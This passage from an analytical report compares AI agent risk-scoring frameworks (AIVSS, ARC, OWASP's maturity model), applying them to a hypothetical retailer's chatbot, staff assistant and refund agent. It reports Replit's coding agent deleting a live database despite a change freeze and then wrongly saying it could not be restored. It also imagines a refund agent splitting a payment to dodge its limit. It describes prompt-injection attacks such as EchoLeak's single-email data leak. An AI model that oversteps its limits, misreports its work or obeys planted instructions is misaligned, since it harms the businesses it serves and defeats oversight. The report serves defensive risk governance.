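| Base score | Score in B | Score in C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 5.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

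AIVSS gives a severe flaw nearly the same score in an agent as in a read-only assistant. That is acceptable if the retailer only wants to know what to fix first, since it should fix a flaw scored 9.5 at once in either system. But it makes AIVSS a poor guide to which system needs the stricter tier.

In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal over a long conversation. The base score is only 2.1, but the final score is 7.1. OWASP advises the owner to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the original flaw would do little. A reviewer can follow this advice by looking at which traits have the highest scores.

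The formula often produces high scores. Of OWASP's ten examples, seven are Critical and three High, although only three had a Critical base score. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a company with those ten flaws would rank seven of them equally at the top. Krisper calls this range compression, in which a coarse scale gives very different risks the same grade.

Because no score can exceed 10 before the mitigation factor is applied, a flaw with strong protection can score at most 6.7, which is Medium, and a flaw with partial protection can't be rated Critical. In C, strong protection would lower the poisoned-store flaw's score from 8.2 to 5.5. That is below its base score of 5.8, although OWASP describes the base score as a floor.

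OWASP limits this problem by assuming no mitigation unless the assessor can show that the protection works under realistic attack. It also calls the 0.67 factor provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report results. Until then, the retailer would do better to leave the factor at 1 and record its protections separately.

### How stable are the scores?

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) applied an earlier version, 0.5, to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They identified 48 threats and scored each one separately for every system design it applied to. Eight reached High in at least one design.

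One threat is that an attacker reuses a valid payment authorisation. Its base score is 8.9. Version 0.5 averaged the base score with the factor sum, which lowered the score to 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents that could reuse the authorisation at the same time. The version 0.8 formula gives about 9.3 and 9.4 for the same inputs, although the two versions' lists of traits differ slightly. The threat's rating therefore rises from Medium to Critical, even though the protocol and the attack are the same.

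One improvement in the newer formula is that it no longer gives a serious flaw a lower score just because the system has few agentic traits. But a company that stored its scores in 2025 can't compare them with new ones, so it should record the formula version and inputs with each score.

Reviewers can also differ on what a trait means. Aviv and colleagues counted non-determinism only where a model's decision helped an attack succeed. OWASP gives non-determinism a full point for a programming error that loses some log records, because the losses vary between copies of the agent. Under the stricter rule, OWASP's score for that error would fall from 8.3 to 7.8, but its rating would still be High.

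OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so averaging them produces a meaningless number. It recommends acting on the severity band instead of the decimals. This is sound, but the formula itself adds ten ranks to produce each score, so the objection to CBRA's arithmetic applies here too. The bands don't remove the problem, because half a point on one trait can decide which band B is in.

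### From a flaw's score to a decision

AIVSS has no rule for combining several flaws into a grade for the whole system. OWASP leaves this to a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff, which uses the scores and its own judgement to rate each system High, Moderate or Low. The rating determines how much testing the system gets before release and whether senior managers must approve it. The retailer could use CBRA's four scores to decide how closely to examine B and C, then use AIVSS to sort any flaws it finds.

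OWASP's project team is also working on a method that uses no arithmetic, based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) describes the version used by CISA, the US cyber security agency. The reviewer answers questions such as whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much the organisation's essential work depends on the affected system. A decision tree then turns the answers into a label for what to do next.

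With a tree like this, nobody has to decide how many 2s equal a 3, because the designer chooses the outcome of each combination directly. Those choices are still judgements, but anyone can read them and object to a particular branch. The question about automation would be especially useful for C, since a script can send a planted email as easily as a person can. The retailer would need to adapt the tree, because CISA designed it for critical infrastructure and included a question about effects on public well-being.

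## The ARC framework: twelve scores and a highest-score rule

The TrustX Agent Risk Classification framework (ARC), from July 2026, classifies an agent by its worst score. Like a decision tree, this rule avoids arithmetic on ranks. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* explains the reasoning behind ARC, which is that a company should grade an agent by what it does, regardless of what its vendor calls it. A product sold as a "helpful assistant" is not low-risk if it executes transactions and reaches several internal systems without human review.

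*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) introduced a different framework with the same initials, Singapore's Agentic Risk & Capability Framework. An inventory that records "ARC: high" should also record which framework the reviewer used.

### How ARC reaches a tier

An assessor first checks whether the system has six properties of an agent, such as adapting and working in repeated rounds. The assessor then picks one of five autonomy levels, which resemble the user roles of Feng and colleagues, and scores the system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The Responsible AI Institute sorts the dimensions into four groups.

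| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and decision power | Autonomy; decision scope; temporal coupling (whether risks compound over time) |
| Action authority and reach | Action authority; system reach; blast radius (the impact radius) |
| Persistence and control | Persistence; reversibility; control over other agents |
| Data authority and confidentiality | Data sensitivity; aggregation (what the system could infer by combining data); egress (exit paths) |

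A system with a 3 on any dimension is high risk, and so is any system at the highest autonomy level, L5. A system with at least one 2 and no 3 is medium risk, and only a system with twelve 1s is low risk.

ARC's low tier includes measures such as documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The medium tier adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. The high tier adds third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the system before launch.

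ARC also reports the average of the twelve scores, with 1.5 as the line between low and medium, but the average never affects the tier. Twelve 1s average 1, which is low by either method. One 2 among eleven 1s makes a system medium, although the average is 1.08. If no score is 3, the average can't exceed 2.0, which is still medium.

A group of agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. If the retailer split System C into an agent that reads email and an agent that pays refunds, the second would be high risk and so would the pair, which seems right. But the rule can miss a danger that exists only in the combination. Suppose a medium-risk agent reads confidential supplier contracts but can't send anything outside the company, while another medium-risk agent emails a few outside partners but reads nothing confidential. Once the two exchange messages, the second could email a contract to a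 partner, but the pair would still be rated medium risk.

### Seven types of system

ARC comes with illustrative scores for seven types of system. They describe typical deployments, not systems that anyone assessed.

| Type | Autonomy level | Dimensions scored 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | L5 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 2.33 | High |
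| Tool-using agent | L3 | System reach, egress | 2.08 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a surgical robot | L5 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 1.92 | High |
| Decision support | L1 to L2 | Data sensitivity | 1.42 | High |
| Transaction agent | L3 | None | 1.25 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | L1 to L2 | None | 1.17 | Medium |
| Coding autocomplete | L1 | None | 1.17 | Medium |

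Decision support, where a system gives advice and a person makes the decision, best shows the effect of the highest-score rule. Its average score of 1.42 would put it in the low tier. But some of these systems work with regulated clinical or financial data, so decision support scores 3 for data sensitivity, and that single score raises it two tiers.

An average over twelve dimensions can hide almost any single problem, which supports ARC's decision to use the highest score instead. A system with one 3 and eleven 1s averages 1.17, the same as a coding autocomplete tool with two 2s. If ARC used only the average, four of the seven types would be low risk. Lehigh University averages six scores in its AI risk tool, but it warns users that a single 9 is a real problem even when the average looks acceptable.

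None of the seven types is low risk. Knowledge assistants and autocomplete tools both get a 2 for persistence because they remember the current session. Nearly every chatbot does that and would therefore be at least medium risk. That leaves the low tier for systems such as a translation tool that handles public text and forgets each request.

Transaction agents make purchases, pay money and handle claims. The illustrative agent's scores are hard to accept because it gets a 1 for action authority, while ARC's rubric gives transaction execution a 3. A 3 would raise the agent's average to 1.42, the same as for decision support, and make it high risk.

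Other scores for the transaction agent also look too low. It gets a 1 for reversibility, although a payment to a stranger is hard to recover. It gets only a 2 for persistence even though it keeps account history across sessions, and under ARC such memory can push a knowledge assistant into the high tier. The low scores would be defensible if a person approved each payment, but ARC describes these agents as relying on people's preferences while executing actions autonomously.

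ARC adds that medium is arguably the lowest possible tier for a customer-facing transaction agent, given US guidance to banks on managing model risk, and that any extension could easily raise the tier. Reviewers will still rate a payment agent differently depending on whether they copy the example, which gives medium, or apply the rubric, which gives high.

### Coding assistants

The assessment starts differently for coding assistants. Instead of the six properties, the assessor goes through a list of 20 capabilities, such as generating tests or querying databases, and then chooses one of four deployment models.

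| Deployment model | What it does | Expected tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autocomplete | Suggests code and changes no files by itself | Low |
| 2, file-level agent | Changes files and runs read commands, with approval | Medium |
| 3, autonomous multi-step | Works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals | Medium to high |
| 4, production-connected | Can access live, cloud or regulated systems | High |

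The assessor also ticks whichever of 20 risk factors apply. Five concern the supply chain, such as the model recommending a software package that doesn't exist. Ten concern manipulation, including prompt injection and hidden instructions in a settings file. The other five concern access, such as leaked passwords and modes that bypass permission requests.

ARC uses the deployment model to check the autonomy level and leaves it out of the calculation. ARC's own example fails this check, because the table of models lists autocomplete's expected risk as low, but the illustrative scores make it medium.

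Even so, the four models are probably the most usable part of ARC, because a developer can recognise their own tool in one of them. The retailer's coding agent, which maintains the website and can deploy its own changes, fits model 4. It would still fit model 4 if database changes required a developer's approval, because it would still be connected to live systems. If it could only edit files on a separate branch, and only with approval, it would fit model 2. The retailer would then have to watch for developers approving whole classes of command in advance, as many users of such tools do, because that would in effect move the agent to model 3.

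### Grading A, B and C

By the letter of the rubric, all three of the retailer's systems are high risk.

| System | Tier by the rubric | Score that decides it | Closest illustrative type | Tier of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping chatbot | High | Blast radius: public-facing | Knowledge assistant | Medium |
| B, staff assistant | High | Data sensitivity: regulated data | Knowledge assistant | Medium |
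| C, refund agent | High | Autonomy: acts without approval | Autonomous agent or transaction agent | High or medium |

The rubric gives A a 3 for blast radius because its impact is public-facing. This confuses how many people can reach a system with how much harm one failure can do. Thousands of shoppers can use A, but a failure puts odd text on one screen and ends with that conversation. In ARC's illustrative scores, knowledge assistants, including customer-facing FAQ agents, get a 1 for blast radius. That fits A better than a 3 does. A would then be medium risk, because it remembers the current conversation.

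B reads customers' personal data, which privacy law regulates in many countries, so it gets a 3 for data sensitivity. The closest illustrative type, company RAG chatbots over internal documents, is rated medium. But under ARC, a RAG assistant that handles regulated data and remembers users across sessions would be high, and assessors are meant to grade the specific system, not its type. High is a fair result for B as built, with the lethal trifecta present.

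C would be high risk on autonomy alone, because it works at L5. It also scores 3 for action authority because it pays refunds. C fits two of ARC's illustrative types, which are in different tiers. ARC lists customer service agents that independently resolve tickets under autonomous agents, which are high risk, and agents that handle payments and claims under transaction agents, which are medium risk.

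The rubric puts A, B and C in one tier. The illustrative types put A and B together, with C either in the same tier or one tier up, so neither reading gives three tiers. If the retailer followed the rubric, a chatbot with no information and no ability to act would need third-party validation and perhaps a board vote. The Responsible AI Institute itself warns against over-controlling low-risk systems.

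ARC also gives the retailer little reason to fix B or C, because a system stays in the high tier until none of its scores is 3. Blocking outside images would close B's known exit path and lower its egress score, but B would still be high because it reads regulated data. B would get no credit for dropping customer email either, because none of the twelve dimensions measures whether outsiders can write what the system reads. Adding a clerk's approval to C would lower its autonomy score, but C would still be high because its action authority would still be 3.

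### Maximum, average and product

The choice between taking the highest score and multiplying the scores matters most for systems that are bad in one respect and ordinary in the others. The scores below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's CBRA, in the order criticality, autonomy, permission and impact. CBRA uses only the product of the scores.

| System | Four scores | Highest | Average | Product |
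|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Loyalty agent | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 16 |
| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 36 |

The product ranks the loyalty agent, which adds points to customers' accounts, above B, an assistant that could leak the whole customer database. The average ranks them equally. The highest score puts B first, which seems the best of the three results. The highest score is also the most stable method, because it uses only the order of the ranks. Changing the label for "high" from 3 to 5 changed the order of B and the loyalty agent under the product, but it can't change their order under the highest score.

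The drawback of a highest-score rule is that it ignores the lower scores. It gives B and C the same rating, even though C has every weakness of B and can also pay strangers. C ranks higher if the scores are multiplied or averaged.

The rule also assumes that a 3 on one dimension is about as serious as a 3 on any other, though it doesn't require anyone to know how much worse a 3 is than a 2. This assumption is roughly plausible for CBRA's four factors, but with ARC's twelve it fails for A, because being open to the public counts as much as handling medical records or acting without supervision. The problem is more in the rubric than in the rule, since A would not be rated high if blast radius measured only harm.

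Twelve dimensions also give a system twelve chances to reach the top tier. If each dimension had a 10% chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, 27% of systems would be rated high with three dimensions and 72% with twelve. Real scores tend to rise together, so the actual figure for twelve would be lower, but adding a dimension under a highest-score rule will probably still put more systems in the top tier.

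### Is the rule too strict?

The institute anticipates the objection that ARC will discourage useful tools. In response, it cites ambient voice technology, which drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. England's National Health Service introduced the technology despite its high-risk features, and the institute says it has drastically improved clinical efficiency.

ARC's main answer is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. It adds that an early warning gives developers time to build protections, and that tools which ignore governance won't survive once the rules become binding law. The first argument is a good reason to use the highest score rather than the average, but it doesn't justify any particular definition of a 3, which is the source of the strictness. The claim about survival is a prediction with no evidence behind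 it yet. The health service example supports ARC a little, because it shows that an organisation can rate a tool high risk and still use it.

If a scheme rates nearly everything high, it doesn't help a company decide where to send its few reviewers. This may be a more serious objection than the one about innovation.

Experience with an older rule suggests that this outcome is avoidable. Radack (2004), in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization*, describes separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which lead to NIST's low, moderate and high baselines. According to Clayton State University's *FIPS 199*, the highest of the three ratings becomes the level of the whole system. The government calls this the high-water mark.

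FedRAMP (2017), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reported that nearly 80% of the services it authorised were at the moderate level, not the top. They aren't a random sample, because their providers wanted government customers. Each service also had only three ratings that could raise its level. The definition of "high" probably matters too, since Radack's examples include major financial loss and loss of life, and public access alone wouldn't qualify.

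US national security systems don't use the high-water mark. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three ratings separate, because this allows a more specific choice of controls and leaves less to adjust afterwards. The retailer could similarly record the highest score in each of ARC's four groups. The scores here follow the rubric where its wording is clear and are otherwise a judgement.

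| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and decision power | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Action authority and reach | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence and control | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Data authority and confidentiality | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A, B and C look different again. B's 3 is for its data, so the reviewer knows to look there, while C needs attention everywhere. A's only 3 comes from the wording about the public, which the reviewer can now see and discount. The retailer would still need a rule for deciding which system to review first, but it would have the facts to decide.

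ARC lists several limitations of its framework. Scoring is subjective, so two people may read the same rubric differently. This matters more under a highest-score rule than under an average, because a disagreement over one of the twelve dimensions can change the tier. ARC currently works best for financial services and healthcare. Its treatment of multi-agent systems needs more work, and new kinds of agent may soon make it out of date.

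An assessment also doesn't cover later changes to a system. This applies to the tests at the TrustX Assurance Lab, which the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched in November to check whether agents stay within their defined boundaries. The institute therefore wants companies to regrade a system when its capabilities change, rather than on fixed dates, and to decide beforehand which changes count. This is good advice, particularly for systems that gain one small permission at a time. Regrading A after connecting it to the customer database would not change its tier, because the rubric already rates it as high risk.

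## OWASP's adoption tiers and governance maturity levels

The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026) grades both the agent and the company running it, whereas ARC gives a system the same tier whichever company runs it. One axis of the OWASP model shows what kind of agent a company runs, and the other shows how well the company can govern agents. A refund agent could therefore be acceptable at a bank that monitors it continuously but not at a shop where nobody reads the logs.

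Ariel Fogel, who co-led the work, presented the model at a London conference on 4 June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Fogel said that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. Their teams already run custom and multi-agent systems under governance suited to AI copilots.

### The two axes

Infosecurity Magazine lists six adoption tiers:

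| Tier | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI | Tools that staff adopt without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | Vendor embedded assistant | A product that the vendor fully controls |
| AT2 | Platform integrated | An AI platform that uses the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Citizen developer agent | An agent that staff configure without writing code, and that acts on real company data |
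| AT4 | Code executing agent | An agent that writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges |
| AT5 | Custom in-house agent | An agent that the organisation built, with its own choice of identity, tools and boundaries |

It also lists four levels of governance maturity:

| Level | Name | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware and ad hoc | Doesn't recognise that agents bring risks of their own; keeps few logs |
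| 1 | Experimentation without guardrails | Runs pilots under general AI policies, with occasional attack tests and no defined limits on autonomy |
| 2 | Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | Names an owner, keeps logs and requires people to make high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically |
| 3 | Integrated, continuous oversight | Sorts workflows by risk, watches them live, can stop them at once and has software enforce its policies |

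Accounts of the model differ on how many tiers and levels it has. Infosecurity Europe (2026), the conference organiser, also describes six tiers and four levels. Other summaries number the tiers up to AT8, and VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* adds a Level 4, at which the organisation keeps adjusting its controls as agents, threats and regulations change.

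The shorter version probably comes from Fogel's talk. Infosecurity Magazine's introduction to the model extends the first axis to multi-agent systems and to federated systems, in which agents work across organisations. It extends the second axis to "adaptive automated enforcement", which sounds like VPN Central's Level 4. The magazine's own lists include none of these, so they are probably the missing tiers and level. A revision could also explain part of the difference. Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* gives the shorter lists and cites version 2.0. A company that records "Level 3" should add the level's name, because Level 3 is the highest level in one list and the second highest in the other.

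### Two cells worked through

A reviewer places an agent on the first axis and the company's governance on the second, then looks up the cell where they meet. A green cell means governance matches the deployment. In a yellow cell, the security and governance teams may not see everything the agent does. A red cell means the company has deployed the agent without the governance it needs, and Fogel advises, "Don't operate in the red cells." The company can either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. The colours in the following two examples are a judgement based on these definitions.

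Suppose the retailer built System C itself and runs it as a pilot. The retailer has a general AI policy and ran one test attack on C before launch. Nobody has limited C's total refunds, decided when it must ask for help or taken responsibility for it. C is at AT5 and the retailer is at Level 1, so the cell for that combination is surely red.

If the retailer invests, it could reach Level 2 by naming an owner, logging what C does and having a clerk approve refunds. Yellow would then seem right, because C could still send hundreds of emails between periodic checks. Fogel argues that monitoring must keep pace with the agents. If C took ten seconds over each claim, five false claims would cost the retailer $1,000, the directors' limit, in under a minute. At Level 3, software would halt C when its payments looked unusual, without waiting for someone to read the log.

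The retailer could instead take away C's refund and email tools, so that C only sorts claims and drafts replies for a clerk. The retailer's existing controls might then be enough, provided the drafts can't load outside images. But the cell would stay red, because C would still be a custom in-house agent and the retailer would still be at Level 1. Removing tools is OWASP's second remedy, but the grid doesn't reflect its benefit because an in-house agent's tier doesn't depend on its tools. VPN Central reports that OWASP also classifies agents as supervised, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. A reviewer would need to record that classification beside the tier.

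The other example is System B, which the retailer buys as part of a vendor's platform. B uses the retailer's data and runs no code, so it is at AT2. The retailer is at Level 2, with a policy, a named owner and monthly log reviews. Staff make every decision themselves, so the cell looks green.

B can still leak the customer database through an image loaded from an outside site. The monthly check would find the leak weeks late, or miss it if the vendor's logs don't show it. The retailer may also be unable to block the images, because the vendor controls how the product displays answers. So B gets a green cell even though it has the full lethal trifecta, while the version of C that can't pay or send anything gets a red one. Neither axis covers the ways data can leave a system, so a reviewer should check those before relying on the colour.

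### Bought or built

The next table places the retailer's three systems twice, with the three-tier rule for comparison.

| System | Bought | Built in-house | Three-tier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping chatbot | AT1 | AT5, if it counts as an agent | 1 |
| B, staff assistant | AT1 or AT2 | AT5 | 2 |
| C, refund agent | AT2, or AT3 if staff configure it | AT5 | 3 |

The tiers rank the bought versions sensibly, although the line between AT1 and AT2 is vague. The vendor controls an assistant inside an email product, for example, but the assistant also uses the company's data. The in-house versions are all at AT5. An in-house chatbot with no records and no tools therefore ranks above a bought agent that pays strangers, and it could rank four tiers above a bought office assistant that reads every employee's mail, since that assistant could be at AT1.

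The order works better as a measure of how much governance falls to the company. A vendor secures the model and tools of its own product, but the retailer has to secure those of any agent it builds. AWS's older matrix, which ranks systems by ownership, follows the same logic. But a company that buys an agent also loses some visibility into it. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research unit of a data security company, says that poor visibility into suppliers keeps many organisations from listing their vendors' agents accurately. A red cell also signals danger, which depends on what the agent can reach as well as on who has to look after it.

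AT4's place in the order is also doubtful. A coding agent that runs commands with a developer's cloud privileges can do far more damage than an in-house chatbot one tier higher. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports OWASP's counts of published security advisories for agent software. The workflow platform n8n has the most, with 57, followed by the coding agent Claude Code, with 22. They would normally fall under AT3 and AT4. These counts are weak evidence against the order, because popular projects attract more advisories and companies seldom publish any for agents they built for themselves.

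The same difficulty would appear at the top of the longer axis. An agent that only exchanges delivery times with a courier's agent would outrank C because it crosses a company boundary. The order is easier to justify here because neither company controls both ends of the exchange, but the retailer would still benefit from recording both grades. If the retailer bought C, C would be AT2 and tier 3, meaning that the vendor does much of the work and the retailer could still lose a lot of money.

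### Finding unapproved AI

AT0 covers tools a company doesn't know about, while the other tiers are based on the tool itself. VPN Central includes personal agents, browser assistants, coding tools and workflow automations under AT0. If the company knew about them, they could belong anywhere from AT1 to AT4. The low number therefore doesn't mean low risk, and nobody can grade such a tool meaningfully until they find it and learn what it can read, send and run.

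Suppose a clerk connects a personal AI assistant to the mailbox for refund claims, to get help with replies. The assistant reads strangers' email, sees customers' details and can send messages. Even if the retailer fixed both B and C, it could still lose the same data through this assistant, which is on none of its lists. No AT0 cell could probably be green, even at Level 3, because a live dashboard shows only the agents that someone has connected to it.

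Unapproved AI use is common. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's contributors found it in almost every organisation they examined, and according to IBM data in the same report, only 37% of organisations have a policy to detect it. Rubrik Zero Labs cites a finding by the security company UpGuard that 40% of employees use unapproved AI applications every day. That figure covers AI applications in general, so it doesn't show how many of them can take actions.

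SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* warns that blocking AI tends to push its use further out of sight, and advises companies to look for the tools actually running, whether or not they are approved. The retailer could check which outside applications have permission to read staff mailboxes and which AI services appear in its network records. It would still miss some tools, because people often turn off the company's network connection to get round its controls, as Rubrik Zero Labs notes.

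The retailer should therefore also ask its staff, and it will probably hear more if it promises not to punish anyone who answers. Offering an approved alternative helps too. Infosecurity Europe describes an internal marketplace at Lloyds Banking Group, where the bank registers and governs all its agents. The clerk with the personal assistant mainly wants help writing replies, and might be happy with a registered tool that drafts them and can't send anything.

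### Keeping the list up to date

An inventory takes continuing work. VPN Central suggests recording each agent's owner, the account it uses, the tools it can call, how much approval it needs and how to stop it. OWASP also wants an AI software bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets, connectors and outside tool registries that an agent depends on.

The components change quickly. OWASP followed 53 agent projects, and Help Net Security reports that seven of them released updates at least daily, including one that averaged a release every eight hours. If the retailer typed version numbers into a spreadsheet, some would be out of date by the next morning. It could instead have software keep the record, or it could hold each agent at a fixed version and update on a schedule, which would delay some security fixes.

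A small company can't document everything to this standard. Sotiropoulos acknowledged at the launch that constant new guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on readers. OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides* lists ten documents, one of which opens a twelve-part playbook on data security. Sotiropoulos advises companies to find the most advanced agents in use, start with the riskiest workloads, and then decide whether to add controls or restrict the agents. The retailer needs at least a rough list before it can tell which workloads are riskiest. At first, the list could have one line for every AI tool, with full entries only for those that read private data or have sensitive tools.

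### Who checks the governance level?

A company can place itself on both axes, and Saleme's main criticism is that neither axis records who verified the result. Two companies claiming Level 3 would share a cell even if one relied on its own testers and the other underwent an independent attack test with published evidence. Saleme compares this with SOC 2, an audit standard for service providers, in which a Type I report describes a provider's controls as designed and a Type II report tests whether they worked over a period.

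Companies' own answers may be unreliable. Rubrik Zero Labs found that 80% of leaders claimed strong or complete oversight of their agents, including 23% who claimed complete oversight, and called these figures "undoubtedly high". Rubrik has products to sell, but its doubt seems justified because so few organisations have a policy for detecting unapproved AI.

Saleme proposes a third axis for the type of evidence, using five classes from a public evaluation of payment systems for agents. The last column applies these classes to a limit that requires C to stop after paying $800 until a person has checked its refunds.

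| Class | Evidence | Example for C |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documents or settings | The payment system's settings include the limit |
| E2 | The response to a request as it arrives | A claim above the limit gets a refusal |
| E3 | What happens at settlement | No money leaves the retailer's account |
| E4 | Replayed attacks and lasting effects | An attacker can't reuse an old approval a week later |
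| E5 | Isolation between contexts, with checks that normal use works | One customer's messages can't change another's refund, and honest claims still go through |

Each class limits what a company may claim. If C refuses a test claim, that is E2 evidence, and the retailer can't yet say it enforces the limit, because the payment might still go out. This is useful but only partly solves Saleme's problem, because the classes grade the kind of test, and the retailer's own developers could run all five. In the evaluation Saleme describes, outsiders can repeat the tests using public code, which they couldn't do with a retailer's private payment system.

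Saleme expected the EU AI Act's high-risk obligations to require such evidence from August 2026, but they now start in December 2027.

A single governance level can also mislead because it combines several practices that a company may not have developed equally. The retailer might have an excellent kill switch, a Level 3 practice, but no named owner, which Level 2 requires. OWASP SAMM, an older maturity model for secure software that also relies on self-assessment, warns that an average score can hide a zero in a critical practice. The retailer should claim the highest level for which it meets every requirement, including those of all lower levels.

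Some of the people behind the model have a commercial interest in it because their companies sell AI security. The panel for Zenity's *AMA Webinar* (2026) included Fogel, who works for Pillar Security, and Evginey Kokuykin, who runs HiveTrace. That doesn't make their advice wrong, but a retailer with a red cell should consider removing permissions before buying anything.

An outside audit might cost a small retailer more than C saves. As a cheaper check, an employee who didn't build C could switch it off on a busy afternoon, without warning its developers, and count the refunds that still go out.

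## Incidents and tests: does harm follow the tiers?

If an employee switches off System C on a busy afternoon, the retailer learns whether one control works, but not whether C belonged in the top tier. One way to check a tier is to take systems that have already failed, grade them on what their owners could have known beforehand, and compare the grades with the harm each system caused.

Four incidents are useful for this comparison because the systems had very different access. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot could have leaked company data, and a coding agent from the software platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers had not intended. The grades below are judgements, and hindsight made them easier.

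### Attacks and control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "SI control incident" for failures without an attacker. (SI is NIST's new term for AI.) In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. The operator's limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An event that only comes close is called a near-miss.

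An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A footnote excludes prompt injection because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. If a planted email makes C pay a stranger, that is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. Suppose instead that an honest customer is owed $300, and C, without being told to, splits the refund into two payments to get around its $200 limit. That would be a control incident if the retailer considered it significant.

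The retailer should log both kinds, since the money is gone either way, but they need different fixes. Removing strangers' email from C's input would stop the planted instruction but not the split payment. A limit on the total would help with both.

NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores to future work, so their guidance gives no way to rank the four incidents. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, although some of its practices may apply to companies that deploy them.

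### EchoLeak and the read-only assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes a flaw that let an outsider without an account extract data from it by sending a single email. The victim didn't have to click anything. Aim Labs, a security team, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was out by 11 June, according to Willison (2025).

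The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously, so there was no known harm. A leak could still have gone unnoticed, because a victim who never clicks on anything has little reason to suspect one.

A reviewer in 2024 would have put the assistant in tier 2 with System B, since it read private data and this use needed no sensitive tools. It would have ranked lowest under AWS's scopes. EchoLeak shows that a system in the middle tier can have a flaw of the highest severity. Willison describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

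The middle tier is still defensible on the same grounds as for B, since an assistant with no exit path can do much less harm than an agent with a payment tool. But the attack got past several of Microsoft's existing protections. The retailer shouldn't launch B until a test confirms that its block on outside addresses works.

Customers also didn't need to do anything to repair the flaw, because Microsoft fixed it on its side. But they could control how much Copilot could read. A company that had kept Copilot from reading its payroll files could not have lost them this way, whatever tier it had assigned. For a bought assistant, the tier is most useful if it leads someone to limit what the assistant can read before launch.

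### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data. He restored it himself, so the lasting harm was small, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent.

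No attacker was involved. The agent had write access to the live database while doing development work, which would have put it in tier 3 from the start. Yet it passes Meta's Rule of Two and Willison's lethal trifecta test, because it apparently took instructions only from Lemkin.

A security tier should cover accidents as well as attacks, just as OWASP defines Excessive Agency without regard to the cause of the malfunction. Accidents and attacks do damage through the same tools, so a reviewer who has listed what an agent can delete has already done most of the work of assessing both. The worst outcome is also the same whoever caused it. There is a reasonable argument for leaving accidents out, since attackers look for the worst thing a system can do and repeat it, while accidents are usually scattered and often reversible. A tier that covers every kind of failure could also turn into a general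 measure of quality.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, and no software outside the agent enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced three changes. The first two would affect the agent's grade differently:

- **Separate databases for development and live use.** An agent that can reach only invented test records no longer has a tool that can delete anything valuable, so it could drop out of tier 3.
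- **Better rollback.** The agent can still delete live records wherever it has access, so its tier stays the same, but a mistake costs less.
- **A planning-only mode.** The agent can discuss changes without making them, so its grade would depend on what it can read.

Fortune also quotes the agent's explanation that it had panicked. The model generated this explanation when someone asked it for a reason, so it is poor evidence of the cause. Its statement about restoring the data is also poor evidence. ExxonMobil's procedure and CBRA both include the question of whether a company can reverse a system's actions. The way to find out is to try restoring a backup.

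Lemkin's experience alone doesn't establish how common such accidents are, but the many cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest that it was not unique.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

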